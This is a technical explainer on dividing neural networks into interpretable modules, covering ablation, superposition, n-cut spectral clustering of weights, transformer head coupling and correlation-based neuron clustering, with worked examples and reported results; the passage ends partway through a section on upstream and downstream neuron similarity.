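# Modularity in neural networks: dividing a network into parts that can be interpreted separately

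## What is a module in a neural network, and how could modules help us understand it?

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network consists of parts that a person can study one at a time. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples and stores what it learns in a very large set of numbers that no programmer wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what the network computes with those numbers.

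*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: split the network into simpler components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis. If the split is bad, the researcher ends up describing and testing the wrong components. Splitting the network into modules is one proposal for the first step.

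### Neurons, weights and ablation

The basic element of a network is the neuron, or unit, which outputs a single number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the last layer gives good answers. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the same small set of weights is applied across the image, and "neuron" usually means one channel, the map of responses produced by one set of weights. Most language models are transformers. They alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with blocks of ordinary neurons called multilayer perceptrons,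 or MLPs.

To find out what a neuron or group of neurons does, researchers remove it and see what changes. This is called ablation, and it usually means setting its output to zero while the rest of the network runs as before. A group is necessary for a behaviour if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same when researchers keep the group and remove its alternatives.

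Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They found a group of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promotes words starting with a vowel after the article "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", they measured how much ablation changed the model's next-word probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons barely changed the probabilities. They then kept the six, plus four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers, which gave a median of 0.053. The six neurons are therefore necessary and, with the other four, sufficient, but only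 within their six layers, because the attention layers and all the other MLP blocks kept running.

### What counts as a module

Researchers don't agree on what a module is. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) surveys biology, computer science, graph theory and other fields, and finds that their definitions share only the idea that a modular thing breaks down into sub-entities. Some definitions add that modules interact little, or that each has its own function. The division may be hard (no overlaps) or soft (overlaps allowed). The useful sense for interpretability is closer to one that *NeurCAM* (2024) takes from earlier work by Murdoch and colleagues, where a model is modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of it independently of the rest. In this sense, a module is a set of neurons or weights that one can study largely apart from the rest of the network.

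Two properties could make it possible to interpret parts of a network separately. Structural modularity means strong connections within groups of neurons and weak connections between groups. Functional modularity means that different groups of neurons or weights do different jobs. A network can have the first property without the second, even if it has only four neurons.

Suppose neurons A and B in one layer feed neurons C and D in the next, and all four use ReLU. Each input picture shows a circle or a square, never both.

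| | Split wiring | Crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A responds to | any shape | circles |
| B responds to | any shape | squares |
| Weight from A to C | 1 | 1 |
| Weight from B to D | 1 | 1 |
| Weight from A to D | 0 | −1 |
| Weight from B to C | 0 | −1 |

In the split wiring, no signal passes between the pair A–C and the pair B–D, so the structure is perfectly modular. But both pairs have the same function. If the network's output indicates a shape whenever C or D is active, either pair can produce that output alone, so neither is necessary.

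In the crossed wiring, a circle activates A, which activates C and pushes D below zero, so D stays silent. A square activates B, which activates D and silences C in the same way. Removing A and C stops the network from reporting circles but not squares, and removing B and D has the opposite effect. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this pattern, called a double dissociation, as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity. The two jobs are cleanly separate even though all four weights have the same size and no way of sorting the neurons into two pairs keeps more than half of the total connection weight inside the pairs.

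Something like the split wiring also occurs in networks that learn. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons. Each module received its own handwritten digit, and the task required it to identify that digit and to have roughly one more bit of information, namely whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). They varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. The standard score for structural modularity is then *Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), which runs from 0 when every connection is present to 0.5 when none is. Even above *Q* = 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible connections remain, the modules specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum *Q*. It also depended on factors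 that a map of the connections between modules doesn't show, such as how strongly the two digits were correlated and whether the modules had neurons to spare. These are toy networks, but they are enough to show that function can't be inferred directly from structure.

### The argument for modules

Engineered systems are often modular, and one can understand such a system by analysing its parts separately. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks, gives this as the basic reason for wanting modules.

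Suppose a network has 12 neurons and any of them might interact with any other. A researcher would have 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs to examine. If the neurons fall into two groups of six that don't interact, each group has 15 pairs, for a total of 30. Three isolated groups of four have 18 pairs in total. In general, *n* neurons in *k* equal, isolated groups have *n*(*n*/*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so for a large network the number of pairs falls by a factor of about *k*. The reduction is greater when we also count larger combinations of neurons. If each neuron is simply on or off, 12 neurons have 4,096 joint states. Two isolated groups of six have 64 states each, so a researcher who studies them separately has only 128 to examine.

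Real modules are connected to each other, but a few such connections make the network only slightly harder to understand. Adding four between the two groups of six raises the number of connections to understand from 30 to 34. Someone who understands each group and these four connections can understand the whole network.

Checking that a system is safe also becomes simpler if relatively independent modules can be verified one by one. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) makes this point for networks trained by reinforcement learning. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) add that specialised modules would let researchers control separate behaviours independently, and that existing analysis tools need less computation when each has less of the network to search.

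The first assumption behind all of this is that modules interact only weakly. Golechha and colleagues say that interpreting modules in isolation is feasible only if little passes between them. When their algorithm split the neurons of an ordinarily trained image classifier into two clusters, about 0.6 of the squared connection weight lay inside the clusters, compared with 0.5 for a random split. The other 0.4 or so ran between the clusters, which is a lot to ignore. Connection weight is also only a rough measure of interaction. A small weight matters if the neuron behind it is very active, and the two weights of −1 in the crossed wiring change nothing as long as circles and squares never appear together.

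The groups also have to do distinct jobs. If every job is spread across both groups, a description of either group will be nearly as long as a description of the whole network, even if few connections run between them. Béna and Goodman's weakly specialised modules come close to this case.

For modules to help us understand a network, each module has to be understandable itself. If 10,000 neurons are split into two isolated halves, each half still has about 12.5 million pairs of neurons. Simpler wiring doesn't guarantee that individual neurons are easier to interpret either. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which pruning, which removes most of a network's weights, didn't make them so.

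### Why not just study single neurons?

Much early interpretability research treated the neuron, the obvious candidate for a part, as the unit to interpret. Researchers collected the images that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what they had in common, but often found little. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One neuron was highly active for lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

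These neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that intervening on the neuron changes the model's behaviour for each of those concepts. Under either definition, calling such a neuron a "boar detector" after looking at a few boar pictures is an incomplete explanation at best.

The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons. This works because most features are absent from most inputs.

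For example, two neurons whose outputs can be negative can represent three features as directions spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature back by multiplying the neurons' outputs by the two numbers of its direction, adding the results, and setting a negative total to zero. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which becomes zero. The two neurons therefore represent all three features without error as long as only one is present at a time. If the first two occur together, both read 0.5, half their true strength, because three features share two neurons. The first neuron responds to all three features, so nobody could tell what it represents by looking at it alone.

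Superposition may not explain every polysemantic neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that they can also arise incidentally, from redundancy. Redundancy also causes a problem when neurons are tested individually. Shilov and colleagues describe the "an" group as mostly a redundant vote. They found that removing any one of its neurons does almost no damage, while removing several at once can disrupt the prediction. Six separate ablations would therefore have suggested that none of the neurons mattered.

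A network's other built-in parts don't clearly make better modules. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer) are also polysemantic, and that whole layers seem too coarse.

Neurons can still be useful for understanding a network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They also found that neurons describe the model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate superposed features. These results rely on groups of neurons, which is encouraging for attempts to understand networks through modules.

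Saha and colleagues also give a reason for caution about groups, because they found two tasks that were partly separable even though no sorting of the neurons would have revealed it. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at every step, on 11 cognitive tasks, and tried to separate two that share no computation. In the networks that used a smooth nonlinear function called tanh, assigning each neuron to one task or the other gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Using separate directions in the joint activity of all the neurons raised the score to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions no longer had to be at right angles.

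### Three routes, and a verdict from 2022

Räuker and colleagues brought together three ways of getting modules that researchers had mostly pursued separately. They sort methods first by the part of the network each method helps explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations), and then by when researchers apply it. Intrinsic methods shape a network during design or training, and post hoc methods analyse it afterwards.

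The intrinsic approach is to make the network itself modular. A designer can build separate branches, or can leave the modules connected and make them compete for information. Training can also encourage modules to form. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) did this on simple tasks in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecturing that interpretability may become much easier if a network decomposes into smaller modules. The advantage is that the explanation and the computation share the same parts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count a method as intrinsic only if its interpretable components lie on the computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. However, making a network modular constrains it, which can complicate training and limit what the model can express.

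Post hoc methods take a trained network and compute a partition, which divides all its neurons into groups that do not overlap. Some methods, such as the one in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), use only the weights. They usually score a partition by its normalized cut, or n-cut, which is lower when less connection weight crosses between groups. Other methods group neurons by how they relate to inputs and outputs. Post hoc methods require no retraining, but the network may not have clear divisions to find.

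The remaining route is to interpret a set of redundant neurons as a module, which Räuker and colleagues suggest in a single sentence of their survey's discussion. Networks contain many unnecessary neurons, and some of these are redundant, meaning that other neurons in the layer already carry their activity. If six neurons carry the same signal, one explanation can cover all six.

In their survey, Räuker and colleagues wrote that post hoc partitioning methods have had "very limited success in finding highly-composite partitionings in models", that is, in showing that a network is made up of many distinct parts. They gave no figures to support this judgement, and they proposed combining partitioning with intrinsic methods.

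Shilov and colleagues later found thousands of neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B, a far larger network than most earlier partitioning work used. For 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one group passed their tests and accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The figure falls to 3.3% if the explanation has to cover twelve or more layers. But these groups can overlap, and they don't have to cover the whole network. They are evidence that a large model contains small, reusable sets of neurons, which is a weaker claim than that the model divides into modules.

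## How can a trained network be divided using its weights alone?

Grouping neurons by their weights doesn't require running the network on example inputs, so the groups don't depend on the choice of examples. But weights only reveal structural modularity, so researchers still have to test whether the groups do different jobs.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper, Hod and colleagues tried dividing more than a hundred image classifiers using only their weights. They turned each network into a graph, partitioned it with a standard algorithm, and scored the partition by its n-cut.

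### From a network to a score

A network can be treated as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In an MLP, each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the weight connecting them, so −0.9 and 0.9 count the same. Filan and colleagues leave out neurons that have lost all their connections to pruning. In a convolutional network, each channel is a node, and the edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the small grid of weights that connects them.

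Write *A*ᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between neurons *i* and *j*, with zero meaning no edge. The n-cut is built from three quantities:

- The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges: *d*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ.
- The volume of a group *X*, vol(*X*), is the sum of the degrees of its neurons.
- The cut weight of a group, *W*(*X*, rest), is the total weight of the edges that lead from *X* to neurons outside it.

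For a partition into *k* groups *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ,

n-cut = *W*(*X*₁, rest)/vol(*X*₁) + … + *W*(*X*ₖ, rest)/vol(*X*ₖ).

Without the division by volume, the cut with the lowest total weight would often separate a single weakly connected neuron from the rest of the network. Some definitions differ from this one by a factor of two, so n-cuts from different papers aren't always comparable.

The n-cut divided by *k* is the probability of leaving a group in one random step. The step starts from one of the *k* groups, chosen at random, and follows one of the edges attached to its neurons, picked with probability proportional to its weight. If we assigned neurons to *k* equally large groups at random, about (*k* − 1)/*k* of the weight would lead out of each group, and the n-cut would be about *k* − 1. This gives a rough baseline of 3 for four groups and 11 for twelve.

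### Finding the groups

Suppose inputs *a* and *b* feed hidden neurons *c* and *d* with these weights:

| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every neuron has degree 1, so every pair has volume 2. The partition {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} cuts the two weak edges, whose total weight is 0.2, and its n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. The partition {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*} cuts the two strong edges and has an n-cut of 1.8. Separating the layers, {*a*, *b*} from {*c*, *d*}, cuts all four edges and has an n-cut of 2.

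With four neurons we can try every partition. With a thousand we can't, and finding the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Spectral clustering, which Shi and Malik developed for dividing images into regions, finds an approximate answer. It starts from the normalized Laplacian,

*L* = *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*),

where *A* is the table of edge weights and *D* is a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of *L* is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that *L* merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. In the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, neurons that share heavy edges tend to have similar numbers.

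In the example all degrees are 1, so *L* has ones on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. Multiplying *L* by the list (1, −1, 1, −1) for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* changes the entry for *a* to 1 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2, and the other three entries also shrink to 0.2 times their old value. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.2, and its signs put *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*. The full set of eigenvalues is 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1), which puts all four in one group. The other three equal the n-cuts of the three partitions above because the example is symmetric. In general, no division into two groups can have an n-cut below the second-smallest eigenvalue, so 0.2 is the best possible score here.

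To find *k* groups, the algorithm takes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each neuron's *k* entries in them as its coordinates. It then sorts the points into *k* clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points. In the example, *a* and *c* are both at (1, 1), while *b* and *d* are both at (1, −1). A real network's points are grouped much less neatly, and the algorithm may miss the partition with the lowest n-cut.

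### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues measure absolute clusterability by the n-cut, where a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. But a network can have a low n-cut just because most of its weights are zero or nearly zero. When a few large weights are scattered at random, some groups of neurons will happen to have few heavy edges between them. A pruned network would therefore look more modular than an unpruned one even if pruning had removed weights at random.

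Relative clusterability is meant to account for this. The researchers randomly shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix, run the same clustering on the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times. Shuffling moves the weights within each layer but leaves their values and the network's architecture unchanged. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled networks, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 51, or just under 0.02.

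The comparison is imperfect because shuffling also evens out differences between neurons. If training gives some neurons much heavier connections than others, shuffling spreads those heavy connections across the layer, which could change the n-cut even if the original network had no real groups. A lower n-cut than the shuffled networks have shows that the placement of the weights matters, but not necessarily that the network has modules.

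### What trained networks scored

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), introduced a measure of modularity based on graph clustering and applied it to MLPs trained on small images. In one test, the 2021 paper divided each pruned MLP into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. The MLPs were trained on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). All ten Fashion-MNIST networks and seven of the ten MNIST networks were more modular than every shuffled copy. So were all twenty networks trained with dropout, which silences random neurons during training.

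For their main experiments, Filan and colleagues used twelve groups and 50 shuffles. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruning removed 90% of the weights. Each row of the table gives averages over five networks trained on MNIST. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularization penalizes their squares.

| Training | Pruned? | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Beat all 50 shuffles |
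|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Before training, these networks have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Ordinary training lowers the n-cut slightly, and pruning lowers it much more. But most of the effect of pruning also appears in shuffled versions of the networks, whose n-cut falls from 10.17 to 9.18. Dropout widens the gap between a pruned network and its shuffled versions from 0.30 to 0.90, so dropout seems to change where the weights end up.

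In the L1 row, the shuffled networks are far more clusterable than the trained one. A plausible reason is that L1 leaves few weights far from zero. Scattering those at random would produce many small groups of neurons with almost no connection between them, which gives a low n-cut. If so, the shuffles are a poor baseline for networks trained with L1.

The results for convolutional networks are less encouraging. None of the 40 small pruned convolutional networks beat all 50 of its shuffles. A larger network, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), did so in only nine of its 25 pruned copies, and different training methods gave opposite results. With dropout and pruning, the copies averaged 6.34 against 7.98 for their shuffles, and all five beat all 50. With pruning but no regularization, they averaged 8.13 against 3.60, and none beat all 50.

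The researchers also tested six well-known networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, comparing each with 100 shuffles. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99. This is strong statistical evidence of a difference, but the difference is small. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, against 4.185 for its shuffles, a gap of about 1.4%. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six at 2.906, but its shuffles averaged 2.938. Nearly all of its clusterability therefore comes from the parallel branches in its architecture, which shuffling preserves, rather than from training.

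### Where does the clusterability come from?

Clusterability appears when a network learns, and training alone doesn't produce it. Filan and colleagues tested this by training MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, an MLP couldn't learn the labels, and its n-cut stayed at its pre-training level even after 1,000 passes through the data. After pruning, it was no more clusterable than its shuffles. With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised every label, and after pruning, all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

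The memorising networks in this experiment had an average n-cut of 8.75, slightly better than the 8.88 of the corresponding MNIST networks, even though random labels have no natural sub-tasks such as detecting loops or strokes. If a network can become just as clusterable by memorising random labels, clusterability isn't good evidence that it has broken a task into sensible parts.

The researchers also tested whether pruning alone explains the clusterability, by determining which connections survive. They shuffled only the non-zero weights of pruned MLPs, leaving the pattern of connections intact. The resulting networks were more clusterable than networks with all their weights shuffled, so the pattern of connections matters. But the trained networks were more clusterable still, so the sizes of the surviving weights matter too.

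Another approach is to build a task that should reward modules. For the "halves" datasets, Filan and colleagues squeezed two images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both images belong to the same class, and that class is the answer, so a network could find it by looking at only one half. In the "diff" version, the two classes are chosen independently and the answer is their sum modulo 10, so a 7 next to a 5 gives 2. The network has to identify both images and combine the results, but the neurons that process one half don't need any input from those that process the other.

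| Dataset (pruned networks) | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, diff | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, diff | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |

The MNIST result is what one would hope for, but the Fashion-MNIST result is not very convincing because the gap barely grows and the "diff" networks have the higher n-cut. Even for MNIST, 8.46 is a poor score for a task that a network could mostly solve with two separate halves. The "diff" task is also harder (test accuracy after pruning was 94%, against 99.5% for "same"), which may explain part of the gap.

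Other tasks also gave mixed results. For convolutional networks, the researchers put the two images in separate colour channels instead of side by side, and after pruning no network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles in either version. They also mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines, expecting different parts of the network to handle the two kinds of picture. Such a split should have made the n-cut lower than for either dataset alone, but without dropout it was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for MNIST.

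The clearest success was an MLP trained to compute 512 polynomials of two inputs. All are sums of the same few terms, such as *x*²*y*, so a network could compute each term separately and then add them. Without regularization, the pruned networks averaged 8.01, against 9.30 for their shuffles. Reusable intermediate results may lead to more clustering than parallel inputs do, but the evidence comes from a single artificial task.

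### What the n-cut can get wrong

The absolute scores are the most direct reason for doubt. The best average in the MNIST table is 8.34, which gives about 0.70 when divided by the number of groups, twelve. This means that about 70% of a typical group's connection weight leads out of the group, compared with about 92% for random groups. In absolute terms these networks are far from modular, even though many were clearly more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Golechha and colleagues likewise found highly enmeshed clusters in ordinarily trained models.

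The n-cut can also be low for reasons unrelated to modules. For instance, it depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the network's output. If we multiply all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, the output stays the same. We can extend the earlier example by making *c* and *d* ReLU neurons that each feed two outputs, *e* and *f*, with all four new weights equal to 0.5. The partition {*a*, *c*, *e*}, {*b*, *d*, *f*} then has an n-cut of 0.6. Rescaling *c* and *d* in this way lowers the n-cut to about 0.21, because the well-separated first layer now has much larger weights than the mixed second layer, but the network is no more modular than before. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have low n-cuts, they fixed the size of each neuron's incoming weights to prevent this. Ordinary training doesn't reward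 a low n-cut, but an ordinary network's n-cut still depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Tiny groups cause a different problem. A few neurons that have become disconnected from everything else have a cut weight of zero, so they add nothing to the n-cut. If eleven of the twelve groups are fragments like this and the twelfth is the rest of the network, the n-cut is zero, a perfect score even though the main part of the network hasn't been divided. This occasionally happened with L2 regularization. The researchers retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, which is reasonable, but someone had to look at the partition and decide whether to believe the score.

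The groups may also be stages rather than parallel modules. When Filan and colleagues asked for only two groups, none of their 40 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions, although the n-cuts were only about 0.32. The algorithm probably cut the network by depth, with the early layers in one group and the late layers in the other. An MLP with four hidden layers has five sets of weights. If each set had the same total weight, cutting through the middle one would give an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4, whatever the network had learned, and any shuffled version could be cut the same way. With more groups, cutting by depth is no longer enough, and the results for four, seven, ten and twelve groups broadly agree.

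### Neurons in the same layer

Most methods for finding communities in a graph assume that members of a community are connected to each other. In an MLP, neurons in the same layer share no edges, so the n-cut can group them only if they connect strongly to the same neurons in the layers before or after. Two neurons with similar roles but different neighbours will look unrelated.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, had already introduced a method designed to handle this difficulty. They divide each layer separately, grouping neurons with similar patterns of connections into communities. First they replace each weight with 1 if its absolute value reaches a threshold and with 0 otherwise. They then assume that each community in a layer has its own probabilities of connecting to each neuron in the layers before and after. An algorithm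 alternates between estimating these probabilities and estimating which community each neuron belongs to, until the fit to the observed connections stops improving. Finally, they draw a simplified network in which each community is one node.

Unlike Filan and colleagues, they tested their method on a problem where they knew the right answer. They generated data from three unrelated networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and trained a single network on all the data at once. The method recovered the three networks from the trained network's weights. When they linked the three original networks, the method still separated the neurons almost correctly with up to seven bundles of links, but failed with eight or more. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), repeated the three-network test with an extra hidden layer and found that each community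 related only to its own network's inputs and outputs. These tests show that weights can reveal existing modules, but not whether a network trained on an ordinary task has any.

Watanabe and colleagues also asked whether modular networks perform better. On the artificial data, networks with clearer communities usually made smaller errors on new examples, with correlations as strong as −0.61. On statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was close to zero (−0.028). The communities there still provided a readable summary, in which one group of inputs, including the numbers of households and of people moving away, fed a group of outputs that included births, deaths and marriages. But the researchers had no statistical test for whether such a grouping was right, and they acknowledged that some communities changed with the settings.

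A more common choice is the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between communities to maximise the modularity score *Q*. *Q* is the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share expected if each node kept its degree but connected at random. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle found in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that the algorithm works badly on MLPs. Input neurons connect to so many others that they blur the boundaries between communities, and the communities often span too few layers to include a whole computation.

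One extension of the Louvain method leaves out the inputs at first, then attaches each one to the community it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring communities as long as this improves a score. Half of the score is isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. The other half measures agreement with groups based on the neurons' activity, so the method no longer uses weights alone. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% on average over the plain Louvain partitions, in small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and a training penalty that already encouraged modules.

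### Partitioning a language model

The graph in these methods joins neurons in neighbouring layers. That doesn't suit a transformer, because its attention heads and MLP neurons all read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. A head in layer 1 can therefore pass information directly to a head in layer 9.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses a different kind of edge. Each head adds to the residual stream in certain directions and reads from it in certain directions. If the matrix *W* describes what one component writes and *R* describes what a later one reads, their coupling is

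*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The coupling is zero if the reader ignores everything the writer adds. It reaches 1 if both use a single direction and it is the same one. Multiplying *R* or *W* by a constant leaves *C* unchanged, so this score doesn't have the n-cut's rescaling problem. It also has an exact chance level: for randomly oriented components, the average of *C*² is 1/*d*, where *d* is the length of the residual stream (768 in the smallest GPT-2).

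In randomly initialised models, nearly all pairs of heads sit near this level. After training, 70–89% of pairs in the seven models Wang examined lie more than two standard deviations above or below it. Nearly half of GPT-2's pairs are significantly above it, too many for a useful graph. Wang therefore keeps only pairs whose coupling is exceptional among pairs of the same type separated by the same number of layers. This leaves 717 links between 133 of GPT-2's 144 heads.

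The Louvain algorithm divides these 133 heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each spans at least eight of the twelve layers. Running the algorithm from ten random starting points gave broadly similar partitions, whose average agreement with the first partition was 0.84, where 1 is identical and 0 is chance. One community contains all five of GPT-2's strongest induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Wang confirmed by ablation that the community as a whole matters for this kind of copying.

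This result is better than the image classifiers would suggest, but the communities are still far from isolated. Their modularity *Q* is 0.283. If the heads were about equally well connected, communities of these sizes would contain about 21% of the link weight by chance, so the score implies that they contain roughly half. The other half runs between communities, even though Wang had already discarded all but the strongest couplings. The communities also don't stay small. The one that contains most of the top induction heads has 184 of 720 heads in GPT-2-large and 443 of 1,024 (43%) in Pythia-2.8B. Interpreting a part that large isn't much easier than interpreting all the heads.

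The partition can also change with the formula used to measure connections, even when the weights stay the same. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) ranks pairs of GPT-2 heads without dividing them into groups. It compares its own score with the composition score, which for heads is the same as Wang's coupling. In a circuit that researchers had previously traced by hand, the links from one head to several others were among the strongest under the new score but not under the composition score.

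Wang's partition also leaves out the MLP neurons. Wang scored all 623 million eligible neuron pairs in GPT-2 and found 2,066 with a coupling of at least 0.5, where chance would produce essentially none above 0.23. This suggests real structure, but 2,066 strong links are few among 36,864 neurons, and Wang didn't try to divide the neurons into groups. All of these couplings show only which components could communicate. A channel between two heads may carry nothing on most inputs, which can only be checked by running the model.

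## How can neurons be grouped by what they do?

Running a network on examples shows which inputs activate each neuron and how each neuron affects the network's answer. Researchers can then group neurons that behave alike, even when no weight connects them. The simplest methods compare only the neurons' activity. More demanding methods group neurons that influence the same predictions, then remove each group to check whether the network relies on it.

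### Correlation with inputs and outputs

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, described each neuron by a list of correlations between its activation and each input and output value across the examples. Each correlation is between −1 and 1. A network that classifies digits from 14 × 14 pixel images has 196 inputs and 10 outputs, so each neuron's list has 206 entries.

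If two neurons have the same list with all the signs reversed, the method treats them as having the same role, because the next layer could use either one by reversing the sign of a weight. An algorithm therefore flips the signs of whole lists to make the lists agree as closely as possible.

The neurons are then ready for Ward's method, a standard clustering technique. It starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the neurons and their cluster's mean. Merging clusters of *n*₁ and *n*₂ neurons with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ adds

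*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) × ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖².

If the squared distance between the means of two clusters is 1, merging them adds 0.5 if each is a single neuron and 5 if each has ten neurons. Small clusters therefore tend to merge first. The mergers form a tree, which a researcher can cut to get any number of clusters.

When Watanabe cut the tree for a digit classifier into four clusters, some had roles that were easy to interpret. One responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and it correlated positively with the answer "6" and negatively with "7". Other clusters were harder to describe. One correlated negatively with a region shaped like a 9 and positively with the rest of the image, and it was associated with the answers "2" and "6". Further down the same branch was a small cluster whose correlations with the answers were all weaker than 0.2.

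Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to determine which clustering best represents the network. The correlations also don't measure what a neuron does to the output, although Watanabe calls them "effects". Two neurons that respond to sixes will both correlate with the answer "6", even if the output layer doesn't use one of them.

### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Watanabe's lists combine a neuron's relation to the inputs with its relation to the outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) separated the two in *Clustering units in neural networks* and asked whether both produce the same groups.

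The researchers call two neurons similar upstream if the same inputs drive them. They measure this by the covariance of the neurons' activations across images, and by whether small changes to the same pixels affect both neurons. Two neurons are similar downstream if they affect the network's behaviour in the same way. One measure of this is whether small changes to the two neurons move the same outputs. Another is the second derivative of the network's error, which shows how much the effect of changing one neuron depends on the other. The researchers used each of these four measures with and without normalization, for a total of eight.

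Two neurons can respond to similar inputs but affect different outputs. For example, both might respond to a vertical stroke, while one affects only the score for "1" and the other only the score for "4".

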